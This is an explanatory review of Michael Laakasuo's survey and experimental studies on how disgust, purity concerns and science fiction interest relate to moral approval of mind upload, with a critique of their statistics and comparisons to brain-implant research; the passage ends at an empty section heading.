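# Michael Laakasuo's studies of disgust, science fiction and moral approval of mind upload

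## Mind upload, the story participants read and what was measured

Mind upload is the transfer or copying of a person's mind from the brain to another medium, usually a computer. Neuroscientists use a stricter term, whole brain emulation, for a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces the causal processes inside that brain. Nobody can do this for a human being. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections between them, called synapses, according to *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, an article from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research. Models of worms and fruit flies now reproduce some of the animals' behaviour, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Work on mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and the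 largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre.

For a long time, hardly anyone had asked ordinary people what they thought of mind upload. A group at the University of Helsinki led by the cognitive scientist Michael Laakasuo did so in four studies with 952 participants. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) wanted to know who condemns mind upload, who approves of it, and whether the details of the procedure make any difference.

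Laakasuo and colleagues argue that almost every culture has had rules about how souls may move and where they may go. In Egyptian myth, the gods weighed a dead person's heart against a feather. For the Orphic Greeks, the purity of a soul affected the trials ahead of it. Siberian shamans send their spirits into other bodies and other worlds, and communities sometimes welcome these journeys and sometimes forbid them. Psychologists have also found that people readily separate mind from matter, a habit known as intuitive dualism, and earlier research ties norms of purity to disgust. Together, these ideas suggest that people may see mind upload as moving a soul, and that disgust may help them decide whether it is allowed. This argument rests on other people's work. None of the four studies had a scale for beliefs about souls, and the closest measure was a religiosity scale with items such as "Praying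 regularly".

The paper's modern example is Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics. According to the paper, Kass condemned the development and use of such technologies by openly appealing to his own disgust, which he called the "wisdom of repugnance". Laakasuo and his co-authors cite him only through *To Be a Machine*, a 2017 book by the journalist Mark O'Connell. They give his target as mind upload in their introduction, but as transhumanist technologies in general in their discussion, meaning technologies for overcoming the limits of human biology. Kass's phrase implies that we can learn what is wrong from our disgust. Laakasuo and his co-authors treat him instead as an example of an influential public figure whose verdict followed his disgust, and they ask whether other people's verdicts do the same. A survey can answer that question, but it can't settle whether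 Kass was right to trust the feeling.

Laakasuo and his colleagues called the work "purely exploratory" and wrote that they began with no specific hypotheses, though they did expect people who are good at reading others' mental states to condemn upload more. By Study 2, they also expected a link with sexual disgust. But they report no analysis plan fixed in advance, so their findings need confirmation in new data.

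### The story

Every participant read a vignette, a short story that they judged afterwards. In the pilot version, a scientist injects himself with nano-machines that enter his brain and replace his neurons one by one. After each replacement, a copy of that neuron's functioning goes onto a computer. When the last neuron has been replaced, the nano-machines shut down, the scientist's body falls to the ground, completely limp, and he wakes up inside the computer.

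The upload succeeds in the story, so participants did not have to guess whether the procedure would work.

The 2018 paper cites a passage in *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, as one model for this story and calls the procedure a Moravec transfer. The original scene is much more graphic. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) casts the reader as a patient lying on an operating table, fully conscious, with the skull open. A robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain, measures the top few millimetres and writes a program that simulates them. Pressing a button switches from the living tissue to the simulation, and the patient can press it repeatedly to check that nothing feels different. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves the hand into the next layer. At the end the skull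 is empty, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient's eyes open in a new artificial body.

The Helsinki story keeps the gradual replacement, the lifeless body and the awakening, but leaves out the surgeon, the open skull and the button, which Moravec included to reassure the patient that the copy was accurate. The nano-machines seem to have come from elsewhere. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) used the story again in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* and described their version as based on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who founded the online community LessWrong, citing an old essay on his website. Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with preventing future suffering, wrote the first draft of the story. The 2018 paper thanks him for it, as do Laakasuo and Rodríguez Hannikainen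 (2021) in *The dark path to eternal life*, a later study from the same research programme.

The scientist's body drops in the story because Laakasuo and his colleagues chose a destructive procedure. If the brain survived, there would be two candidates for being the scientist, one in the laboratory and one in the computer, and readers might react to that puzzle instead of to the upload. The researchers added that some advocates of uploading prefer a destructive method anyway, because they regard any physical body as a temporary solution, and that the most realistic ways of mapping a brain involve cutting it into thin slices. The last point still holds, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe mapping at the level of synapses as inherently destructive. However, they describe mapping a chemically fixed brain after death, whereas the scientist in the story is alive when the machines go in.

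The man in the story is alone and does something to himself that leaves his body without signs of life, which can look like suicide. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues concede that the vignette may therefore measure attitudes to suicide as well as to uploading. They changed the story in Studies 1 and 2, partly to address such concerns.

### The approval score

After reading the story, participants rated a set of items about the scientist's actions from 1 to 7. The approval score is the average of these ratings, after reversing those for items worded in the opposite direction from the rest. The pilot used ten items, including "What the scientist did should be illegal" and "How immoral did you find the scientist's actions to be?" The later studies used nine, including "There was nothing wrong with the scientist's actions" and "The scientist should be punished for what he did". Cronbach's alpha,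 which measures how consistently a set of items moves together and has a maximum of 1, was high, at .89 in the pilot and Study 1 and .91 in Study 2.

The paper's scores are easy to misread because the scale changes direction. A high score meant disapproval in the pilot but approval in Studies 1, 2 and 3. Laakasuo and his colleagues attribute the change to translating the items from English into Finnish. The titles of the regression tables for Studies 1 and 2 still refer to predicting condemnation, and lower scores are identified as disapproval only in the notes below the tables.

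The score also covers less than the paper's title suggests. It measures readers' moral judgment of another person's act, not whether they would like to be uploaded or think uploading will ever be possible. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues illustrate the difference by pointing out that most people do not need spectacles, but it would be strange to condemn those who wear them. Similarly, someone who does not want to live in a computer may see nothing wrong with the scientist's decision. Someone else may want to be uploaded but believe it is wrong, since people sometimes want things they disapprove of.

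### Disgust, purity and science fiction

The participants filled in a good many questionnaires, on personality, values, religiosity and much else. Three of them carry the main findings.

The Three Domain Disgust Scale has 21 items, seven for each kind of disgust, which participants rate from 1 (not at all disgusting) to 7 (very disgusting). Examples are "Hearing two strangers having sex" for sexual disgust, "Stepping on dog poop" for pathogen disgust, which concerns sources of infection, and shoplifting a candy bar for moral disgust. The scores describe lasting traits. A person with high sexual disgust sensitivity is strongly disgusted by the sexual situations in the questionnaire, but not necessarily by the scientist. The researchers measured that reaction separately by asking how disgusting or "dirty" his actions felt. The scale matters for Studies 2 and 3. The pilot's procedure also lists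 it, but the paper gives no pilot results for it and presents it as an addition in Study 2.

Purity is one of the five groups of moral concerns in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, along with care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Participants first rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone violated standards of purity and decency" are to deciding whether something is wrong. Then they rate their agreement with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Because it includes the chastity item, the Purity scale overlaps somewhat in content with sexual disgust sensitivity.

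The team measured science fiction hobbyism with its own 12-item scale, which it described as still under development. The scale adds together answers about exposure ("I consider myself a major consumer of science fiction") and interest ("I think science fiction is an interesting topic"). A high score therefore cannot show whether a person has got used to the idea of uploading through books and films or simply likes such ideas.

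### The four samples

The researchers recruited pilot participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. For Studies 1 and 2, they set up a desk in the foyer of a large public library in Espoo, next to Helsinki, and waited for visitors to approach. Volunteers went into a temporary laboratory with four laptops and wore headphones playing pink noise, a steady hiss that masks distractions. For Study 3, the team emailed student associations across Finland, and 391 people opened the questionnaire and 303 completed it adequately.

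| Study | Participants | Women | Mean age | Who they were | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 | 161 | 31.6 | US online workers | Questionnaire |
| Study 1 | 160 | 73 | 39.8 | Visitors to a library in Espoo | Experiment, four versions of the story |
| Study 2 | 221 | 114 | 38.7 | Visitors to the same library | Experiment, four versions of the story |
| Study 3 | 303 | 221 | 25.7 | Finnish students, online | Questionnaire |

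None of these samples is random. The researchers suspect that their volunteers were more curious and open-minded than average, and note that they were younger than Finns in general. The library visitors vary most in age, from 18 to 80 in Study 2. The largest sample, in Study 3, is also the least varied, as its participants are young and nearly three-quarters of them are female.

### How to read the numbers

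Most of the results come from multiple regression, which estimates how an outcome is related to several measures at once. In Study 3, for example, science fiction hobbyism has a regression coefficient, written B, of 0.21 in a model that also contains Purity and sexual disgust sensitivity. If two students have the same scores on Purity and sexual disgust but one scores a point higher on science fiction, the model predicts that this student's approval score will be 0.21 points higher. Over the whole science fiction scale, from 1 to 7, the predicted difference is about 1.3 points on a seven-point approval score.

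Controlling for Purity and sexual disgust means comparing people who score alike on those two measures. It does not account for differences that the model leaves out. The coefficient also does not show that getting someone to read science fiction would raise their approval of mind upload, because the students already had their reading habits before the study and nobody had assigned them.

The 95% confidence interval around the 0.21 runs from 0.10 to 0.33. Loosely, these are the values that fit the data reasonably well. More strictly, if researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the interval leaves out zero.

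In the pilot, lower scores mean more approval of mind upload. The coefficient for science fiction in the pilot's final model (−0.10) therefore shows a positive association with approval, as does the coefficient in Study 3 (0.21), despite the opposite signs.

In the pilot, Laakasuo and his colleagues began with a model containing age and gender. They then added education and social status, followed by religiosity and science fiction, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and the moral foundations, and finally removed whatever was not significant. Along the way, R², the share of the variation in the score that a model explains, rose from 0.03 to 0.23. They calculated that a model with 12 predictors has a roughly 46% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold, even if none of the predictors is related to the score. To guard against this, they ran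 further studies, and when links with three of the moral foundations (fairness, authority and care) did not reappear in later samples, they dismissed them as probable false positives. The link between religiosity and condemnation in the American pilot also disappeared in Study 1 once the moral foundations were in the model, but they found this unsurprising because the United States is among the most religious Western countries and Finland among the most secular.

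## Experiments that changed the technology in the story

Studies 1 and 2 were experiments as well as surveys. A laptop assigned each library visitor at random to one of four versions of the story, and the research assistants did not know which version each visitor read. Random assignment makes the groups of readers alike apart from chance, so if approval differs between versions by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the story rather than from differences between the readers.

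### Where the mind goes

In Study 1, the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Laakasuo and colleagues expected readers to be more tolerant of a scientist who woke up as an android or a chimpanzee than of one who woke up in a computer or an artificial brain. Earlier research had found that people readily dehumanise those who are unlike them, and the team reasoned that similarity leads to familiarity, which leads to acceptance.

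Among the 160 participants, average approval did not differ significantly between the four versions, F(3, 156) = 1.45. F compares the differences between the groups' averages with the spread of scores within the groups, and chance alone tends to produce a value near 1. If the versions made no difference, an F of 1.45 or more would occur about 23% of the time.

Laakasuo and his colleagues concluded that the target of the upload "is irrelevant" to whether people condemn the scientist. That conclusion is too strong, because a study can find no difference simply by having too few participants to detect one, and about 40 people read each version in Study 1.

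How large would a difference have to be for a study like this to find it? Statisticians usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two groups of n people each, and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the demand for 80% power. To turn the result into points on the approval score, we need to know the spread of that score. The confidence intervals in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, the later survey that used the same measure, imply a standard deviation of about 1.45 points. If the library visitors varied about as much, the figures are as follows.

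| Comparison | People on each side | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | In points on the approval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two versions in Study 1 | 40 | 0.63 standard deviations | 0.9 |
| Android and chimpanzee against computer and artificial brain | 80 | 0.44 standard deviations | 0.6 |
| Either of the two changes in Study 2 | 110 | 0.38 standard deviations | 0.5 |

If readers had rated the chimpanzee version half a point lower than the computer version, Study 1 would more often than not have failed to detect the difference. Even if the two averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 0.6 points in each direction.

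The team did not report the comparison in the second row of the table in their article, although it followed from their own reasoning. The overall F test checks for any difference among the four averages, so it is less sensitive to a particular pattern than a test aimed at that pattern. In the extreme case, with all the variation between the two pairs, an overall F of 1.45 would correspond to a t value of √(3 × 1.45), or 2.09, for the predicted comparison, just above the significance threshold of about 1.98. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the article does not give the four averages needed to check.

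The researchers don't report the test needed to show that the target is irrelevant. They would have had to decide how large a difference would matter, and then show that the confidence interval contains only smaller differences.

They also concluded, more broadly, that people condemn the act of transferring a mind, wherever the mind goes. But every participant read about a transfer. A comparison story might have had the nano-machines replace the scientist's neurons one by one and leave his mind in his own head. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the experiment whether readers who disapproved objected to the transfer, to the destruction of the brain or to a man experimenting on himself.

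### Whether the heart stops

Study 2 addressed the worry about suicide. In the original story the scientist's body goes limp, but the text leaves open whether it dies. Laakasuo and his colleagues knew from earlier research that people with strong purity concerns were more likely to condemn suicide. This could explain why such people disapproved of the upload, if they saw it as suicide.

The team told about half of the 221 participants that the scientist's brain activity stopped while his heart kept beating, and told the rest that both stopped. It also varied, independently of the first change, whether the story described how the scientist felt after the upload. The researchers hoped this description would make it obvious that he was still alive.

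Neither change had a significant effect on approval, and every F value was below 1. This is better evidence than Study 1 provides. With about 110 people on each side, an F below 1 means the two averages were within about 0.13 standard deviations, or 0.2 points, of each other. After allowing for sampling error, a true difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations looks unlikely. The study was much less sensitive to combined effects of the two changes, such as a description of feelings that reassures readers only when the heart has stopped. The team had an 80% chance of detecting such an effect only if it was at least about 0.75 standard deviations.

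The bigger problem is that the brain stops in both versions, so someone who thinks a person is dead once the brain is dead has read about a dead body either way. The paper's abstract lists whether the body dies among the details that the researchers had ruled out, but the experiment compared a dead brain and a beating heart with a dead brain and a stopped heart. The paper also reports no check on whether readers noticed the detail about the heart.

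### The needle, the capsule and felt disgust

The scientist injects the nano-machines in the pilot and Study 1, but swallows them in a capsule in Studies 2 and 3. The team made this change because the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues had argued that breaches of the body's outer surface trigger disgust, and a needle breaks the skin. If the needle had disgusted readers, that disgust alone might have produced the link between purity and disapproval.

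Laakasuo and his colleagues did not randomly assign readers to the needle or the capsule, however. To compare the two, they used participants' ratings of how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The average was 2.9 in the pilot, with the needle, and 2.7 in Study 2, with the capsule. But the pilot participants were Americans answering online in English, and those in Study 2 were visitors to a Finnish library. A difference between the countries could have hidden an effect of the needle or made it look as if there was one. Study 1 would have been a closer comparison, since it used the needle in the same library, but the article does not give its average separately.

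The capsule also removes only part of what might disgust someone, because the machines still travel to the brain and take it apart cell by cell.

The ratings are better evidence about disgust in general than about needles. Both averages are well below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical reader did not find the upload very disgusting. This counts against the simple account that people condemn the scientist because the story revolts them. Some readers may still have reacted that way. The standard deviations were 1.7 and 1.8, a wide spread on a seven-point scale, and the minority who gave high ratings may also have disapproved most.

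Disgust would explain the link between sexual disgust sensitivity and condemnation only if sensitive people felt more disgust at this particular story and that feeling accounted for their harsher judgments. Laakasuo and his colleagues measured sensitivity, disgust at the story and condemnation in Study 2, but they published no analysis that combines all three. Even that analysis would have left some doubt, because people often call an action "dirty" when they mean that it is wrong.

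*Moral psychology and artificial agents (part two)*, a book chapter reviewing research on robots and human enhancement, nevertheless describes the condemnation of brain implants and mind upload as "motivated by our innate sexual disgust sensitivity mechanisms". None of the experiments in the 2018 paper supports such a causal claim. The team never ran a randomised comparison that tried to raise or lower disgust, and participants scored low on the one direct measure of the feeling.

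### Brain implants and the limits of the human

Some changes to a story about brain technology do affect people's judgments. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments on brain implants that improve the mind. Five of the paper's nine authors, including Laakasuo, had worked on the mind upload studies. As in those studies, participants read short stories. They were asked whether they approved of the implants, thought them fair and saw the people who had them as less than human.

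Approval depended mainly on how much an implant could do. It might relieve an ailment, raise someone to the best performance a human being can reach, or take them beyond it. People generally approved of the first two and were more opposed to the third. They therefore accepted some enhancement, since raising a healthy person to the human optimum is already more than treatment. Most of the experiments were about memory, but the pattern also held in the parts of Study 5 about general intelligence and emotional stability. Koverola and colleagues also checked whether other details in their stories had an effect and found no reliable ones.

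Laakasuo and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by asking whether purity and sexual disgust are linked to rejecting human enhancement in general. The implant experiments suggest that they may be. People with higher sexual disgust sensitivity were more inclined to condemn the implants, as were people who scored high on the "binding" moral foundations of loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists associate with holding a group together. Koverola and colleagues describe both traits as typical of a conservative worldview. People with more exposure to science fiction were more inclined to approve of the implants. As in the mind upload studies, these are only associations.

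These experiments are still relevant to the idea that people condemn mind upload because it moves a soul. The same kinds of people object to an implant that improves someone's memory, even though it leaves the mind where it was and the body alive. The link between sexual disgust and these judgments therefore does not seem to require a mind to leave its body.

Sebastian Sattler and Dana Pietralla, who were not part of the Helsinki group, found a similar preference for treatment in Germany. *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology* (2022) reports one experiment on devices that stimulate the brain with electricity (1,090 participants) and another on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into signals for controlling a machine (1,089 participants). The participants came from a panel recruited at random by telephone, so the samples are far more representative than those drawn from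 library visitors or student mailing lists. Each person read about one device, used for either medical treatment or non-medical enhancement, and rated how morally acceptable that use was, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 4 (completely acceptable).

For the stimulation devices, enhancement scored 2.15 points lower than treatment, with average ratings near 1 for enhancement and near 3 for treatment. For the interfaces, enhancement scored 1.92 points lower. Both differences are around half the scale.

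They also help to interpret the null results from the library. The German differences amount to 1.4 and 1.2 standard deviations, and Study 1 would almost certainly have detected an effect that big, even with 40 readers per version. The choice between a chimpanzee and a computer therefore appears to matter much less to people than the choice between treating an illness and enhancing a healthy person. But Laakasuo and his colleagues never varied the purpose of the upload. No one read about a dying scientist who uploads his mind because medicine can no longer help him, and the implant and German results suggest that this might have changed readers' moral judgments more than anything the team did vary.

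The German experiments also randomised something similar to the needle and the capsule. Half of the participants read about a device worn outside the head, and half about one implanted in the brain. Implantation lowered acceptability by 0.21 points (0.13 standard deviations) for stimulation devices and 0.35 points (0.23 standard deviations) for interfaces. For stimulation devices, it lowered acceptability when the purpose was enhancement but not when it was treatment. Surgery is risky as well as unpleasant, so disgust may not be the reason. Effects of this size would usually go undetected in a study as small as those in the library, so the needle could have had a similar effect that the Helsinki team didn't detect.

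Personal characteristics made much less difference than purpose. On an 11-point religiosity scale, the most religious people rated both kinds of device only about 0.2 points less acceptable than the least religious did, and they were not significantly less willing to use them. Women and older people were less accepting of the interfaces. Sattler and Pietralla did not include disgust or science fiction in their analysis, so their results do not test the Helsinki findings on those traits. They also treated all enhancement as a single category, so their results cannot confirm that people object specifically to superhuman abilities.

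Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) compared four levels of augmentation in a newer German experiment, reported in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*. They asked 1,142 people about wearable brain-computer interfaces that would restore an impaired ability, maintain an average one, improve it to above average or expand it further still. Participants rated restoration as morally better than the other three purposes taken together, by about 0.4 standard deviations, a much smaller difference than in the 2022 experiments.

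That comparison groups maintaining an average ability with expanding it, so it cannot show whether approval drops at the edge of the human range, as Koverola and colleagues found, or as soon as a device does anything other than repair. A preliminary study by the same team suggests the latter, since people were more willing to use interfaces that restored an ability than interfaces for any other purpose, including maintenance. But that study measured willingness to use a device, whereas the Helsinki experiments measured moral approval.

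## Who condemned and who approved in the 2018 samples

Changing the story made little measurable difference in the 2018 studies, but readers' judgments varied a good deal, and some questionnaire scores predicted them. In all four samples, people who scored high on Purity condemned the scientist more, and people who scored high on science fiction hobbyism condemned him less. Laakasuo and colleagues reported results for sexual disgust in Studies 2 and 3, and in both, people who scored high on it condemned him more.

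The table shows the coefficients from each study's pared-down model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The pilot's signs are reversed from the paper so that a negative number always means less approval.

| Study | Purity | Science fiction hobbyism | Sexual disgust | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | −0.25 (−0.35 to −0.14) | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.18) | no result published | 20% |
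| Study 1 | −0.27 (−0.49 to −0.05) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.38) | not measured | 31% |
| Study 2 | −0.27 (−0.43 to −0.11) | 0.29 (0.16 to 0.42) | −0.20 (−0.32 to −0.08) | 32% |
| Study 3 | −0.14 (−0.28 to −0.00) | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.33) | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.05) | 9% |

The first three models also include other predictors, such as religiosity in the pilot and concern for care in Studies 1 and 2, so the percentages do not reflect these three measures alone.

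To see what the coefficients amount to, take two students from Study 3. One scores 2 on sexual disgust, 2 on Purity and 5 on science fiction. The other scores 5, 5 and 2. The model predicts that the first student's approval score will be higher by

3 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.14 + 3 × 0.21 = 1.56

or about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. That is a large gap, but the two students are far apart on all three measures, and the model explains only 9% of the variation. If approval scores in Study 3 varied as much as in the group's later survey, with a standard deviation of about 1.45 points, individual scores would still scatter around the predictions by 1.45 × √(1 − 0.09), or 1.38 points. The first student would then turn out to be the more approving of the two only about four times in five.

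### Religion, age and gender

Religiosity kept a coefficient of −0.11 in the final American model but fell to −0.01 in Study 1. The same group later wrote in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* that the link appeared only in the American sample.

Before the moral foundations were added to the models, the coefficient for religiosity was −0.18 in both countries, so religious Finns also condemned the scientist more than other Finns did. Adding the foundations shrank the American coefficient to −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.03) and the Finnish one to −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.16). These intervals overlap so much that the studies give no good evidence of a difference between the countries. Participants in Study 2 also filled in the religiosity scale, but the paper contains no result for it.

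Older people condemned the scientist more. In the simplest models of the pilot, Study 1 and Study 2, approval fell by about 0.02 points for each year of age, or roughly 0.8 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. The link was no longer significant once the models included the moral foundations in the pilot and Study 1, or the disgust scales in Study 2. Laakasuo and his colleagues suggest this is because younger people have grown up with films and books about transferring minds. A single survey can't separate that influence from other differences between generations, or from the effects of getting older.

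The gender difference comes from the Finnish samples, where women approved less than men by 0.47 points in Study 1 and 0.61 points in Study 2. In both studies the difference was no longer significant once the team controlled for science fiction hobbyism, and they concluded that Finnish men and women with the same exposure to science fiction are equally accepting. That conclusion is a little too strong, because hobbyism accounted for only about half of the gap in Study 2. The remaining gap was 0.29 points, with an interval that extended to 0.64 points, and it is unclear whether this remaining difference is real.

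In its press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading*, the University of Helsinki wrongly attributed this result to the American data, saying that men were more approving until the researchers allowed for interest in science fiction. In the American pilot, the gender difference was only 0.16 points and was not significant even in the first model, which included just age and gender. The university also said that people in the Finnish experiment disapproved of uploading in general, but the article does not give their average approval score.

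### Measures that predicted nothing

The team did not find the link it had expected between people's judgments of mind upload and their skill at reading others' mental states. In the pilot, the coefficient for the test of reading emotions from eyes was 0.00.

Six broad personality traits, including openness to experience and honesty, also did not predict approval in Study 1. Of the ten basic values measured there, only traditionalism predicted it (−0.29), and it too lost significance when the model included Purity. Worry about infection did not predict approval in the pilot, nor did pathogen disgust or moral disgust in Study 2 (both coefficients were 0.06).

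The pilot included a questionnaire on thinking styles because some visible advocates of mind upload gather around LessWrong, an online community devoted to rationality. People who enjoy careful reasoning approved of uploading more, by 0.19 points for each point on the scale, but this association did not hold once the model included Purity. Laakasuo and his colleagues inferred that low disgust sensitivity, rather than highly rational thinking, might explain approval. But they reported no disgust scores from the pilot, so their inference treats Purity as a stand-in for disgust.

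Laakasuo's team argues that these null results strengthen the findings on purity and disgust, since they rule out the usual alternative explanations. The argument has some force for personality, though a sample of 160 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.22 or larger, and many links between personality and attitudes are weaker than that. For sexual disgust, the team left out some of the more obvious alternative explanations. No published model includes both sexual disgust and religiosity, or both sexual disgust and gender, even though the team cites research showing that women are more easily sexually disgusted than men. Laakasuo and nine co-authors later wrote in *The dark path to eternal life* that the 2018 result held after controlling for political conservatism, but the 2018 models do not include it as a predictor.

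### Death and suicide

Study 2 measured death anxiety with seven statements such as "I fear dying a painful death". People who were more anxious about death approved of the upload slightly more, by 0.14 points for each point on the scale (0.00 to 0.27). When the team added the disgust scales to the analysis, the coefficient fell to 0.12 and then 0.11, and it was no longer significant. Because the coefficient changed so little, disgust explains little of the link. The result was borderline even before the disgust scales were added, and the team tested it only once.

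The finding on suicide is more doubtful. Laakasuo and his colleagues reported that people who condemn suicide approve of mind upload more, "the exact opposite of what could have been expected" from earlier research. They concluded that people most likely do not view uploading as dying, and see it more as a way of extending life.

Taken literally, the paper's description of its suicide scale implies the reverse, that people who accept suicide approved of the upload more. The scale had four items, all permissive, such as "People should have the right to take their own lives". Participants answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and according to the paper, higher scores mean higher approval of suicide. High scores on the outcome mean approval of uploading, and the coefficient was positive, at 0.15 (0.06 to 0.24).

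The description may be wrong and the finding right. The items come from a Swedish questionnaire, Attitudes Towards Suicide, whose original scoring gives the lowest score to someone who completely agrees that suicide is understandable in severe, incurable disease. Ji, Hong and Lee (2016), in *Comprehensive psychometric examination of the attitudes towards suicide (ATTS) in South Korea*, reversed the scoring to make it easier to follow. If the Helsinki team kept the original scoring, high scores would mean condemnation after all.

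The regression table does give some evidence of which way the suicide scale runs, though. When the team added the moral foundations, the coefficient for suicide fell from 0.15 to 0.07 and lost significance. People with strong purity concerns tend to condemn suicide. If a high score means accepting suicide, these people would score low on the scale and also disapprove of uploading, which would produce part of the positive link, and controlling for Purity would shrink it. If a high score means condemning suicide, they would score high while disapproving of uploading, which would partly hide a positive link, and controlling for Purity should have made the coefficient larger. The smaller coefficient therefore favours the description of the scale over the published conclusion, but it isn't proof, because the team added all five foundations at once. According to the article, the data are on Figshare,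 a public repository, and checking the coding of this one variable would settle the matter.

If the description is right, the surprising result disappears, and so does much of the case that people do not see uploading as death. People who object to suicide would also tend to object to the upload, either because some readers thought the scientist was killing himself or because some people simply believe that adults may do as they like with their own lives. The death anxiety result fits the idea of life extension, but nobody asked the participants whether they thought the scientist had died.

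In a later paper, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, the same group proposed that believers in an afterlife may condemn uploading because they condemn suicide. They did not mention the 2018 result, which as published points the other way. They also defended the story by saying that controlling for attitudes to suicide and death anxiety in 2018 had not weakened the links with disgust and science fiction. But the team had dropped the suicide scale before adding sexual disgust, so no published model tests whether the link with disgust survives that control. The science fiction coefficient did fall, from 0.33 to 0.26, when the team added the suicide and death anxiety scales.

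### How the team built its models

In Studies 1 and 2, as in the pilot, Laakasuo and his colleagues removed predictors that were not significant, citing parsimony. This makes the remaining predictors look more certain than they are, because the final intervals don't account for how the model was selected.

In Study 1, purity was not significant when the model included all the predictors (coefficient −0.23, interval −0.49 to 0.01). It became significant only after the team dropped religiosity and several other measures that overlap with it. Science fiction hobbyism, by contrast, was significant in every published model that included it.

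The team also judged false positives loosely. Concern for care, the moral foundation that deals with suffering, was associated with condemnation in Study 1 (−0.23) and Study 2 (−0.25). When the association was not significant in Study 3, they concluded that the earlier results were probably a false positive. Yet the coefficient was negative in all four studies, including the pilot (−0.11) and Study 3 (−0.08). Weighting the four studies by their precision, and using the fuller models for Studies 1 and 2, gives an average of about −0.14, with an interval of roughly −0.23 to −0.05. This estimate is rough because the models differ, but a weak link seems more likely than none. Such a link would be unsurprising, since people who worry about suffering might well object to a man destroying his own brain.

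Some of the published numbers can't be right, though none of the errors overturns a main finding. The two models in Study 3 have identical fit statistics, R² = .09 and F(3, 299) = 9.98, although the second replaces care, which was not significant, with sexual disgust, which was. Judging by the intervals, the second model should explain about two percentage points more of the variation than the first, so either the second explains about 11% or the first explains about 7%. In one of the Study 1 models, the interval for gender is not centred on its coefficient and matches the interval from the pilot, so someone probably copied it by mistake. The same table marks the Finnish religiosity coefficient as significant at p < .001, but its interval ends at −0.02, which implies a p-value of about .03.

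The lists of questionnaires are unreliable too. The pilot's procedure names the disgust scale, which has no pilot results, and omits the scale for worry about infection, which has them. Perhaps the authors named the wrong scale. If the pilot participants did fill in the disgust scale, an American test of sexual disgust has gone unreported. The procedures for Studies 1 and 2 leave out the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so readers can't tell whether participants answered it before or after the story.

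Laakasuo and his colleagues concede that it is unclear how far results from volunteers generalise. But they say a public library was the best place they could think of to find a cross-section of the population, and that most psychologists make do with young female students. This is a fair defence of Studies 1 and 2, but it doesn't apply to Study 3, whose participants were mostly female students.

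Their main reply is that the core results appeared both online and in person, and in two countries. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the science fiction results and, slightly less firmly, for the Purity results. It does not cover sexual disgust, for which the 2018 paper has results only from Finland. Repeating a study also does not remove a bias that all the versions share. All the participants were volunteers, and they always completed at least some of the questionnaires before the story, so they had just described their tastes and principles when they judged the scientist.

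The authors note that psychologists consider 20% to 30% of variation explained to be very high. Study 3, the largest of the four, explained well below that range.

### What a Purity score measures

A link that replicates may still be hard to interpret if it is unclear what one of the scales measures. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) reviewed how researchers had defined purity in papers published from 1990 to 2019. They counted about nine meanings, ranging from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that the main thing these meanings share is the absence of obvious harm to another person. In their view, purity is not a coherent psychological trait, has no special tie to disgust, and is mixed up with religion, politics, how weird an act is and how harmful people think it is.

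Nearly all of these problems apply to mind upload. It is weird, it touches on religion, and readers may see harm in it even though the scientist chose it and nobody else gets hurt. A person with a high Purity score might object for any of these reasons. The score predicts condemnation but does not identify the reason for it, so Laakasuo and his colleagues claim too much when they call Purity an "abstract and indirect measure of disgust".

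The opposing view comes from Moral Foundations Theory, on which the questionnaire is based. Its proponents hold that purity is a distinct moral mechanism, which evolved to keep our ancestors away from poisonous food and diseased corpses and later spread to symbolic matters. The upload studies do not fit this account well. If concern for purity grew out of avoiding infection, one might expect people more sensitive to pathogen disgust to be more condemning as well, but they were not.

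Purity overlaps with sexual disgust, and Study 3 does not show that the two are separately related to condemnation, although the team concluded that they are. The coefficient for Purity shrank from −0.21 to −0.14 when sexual disgust was added to the model, and both measures remained significantly linked to condemnation. But the same result could appear if both questionnaires were rough measures of a single trait, such as a conservative attitude to sex, because each would pick up some of what the other missed.

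### Why science fiction goes with approval

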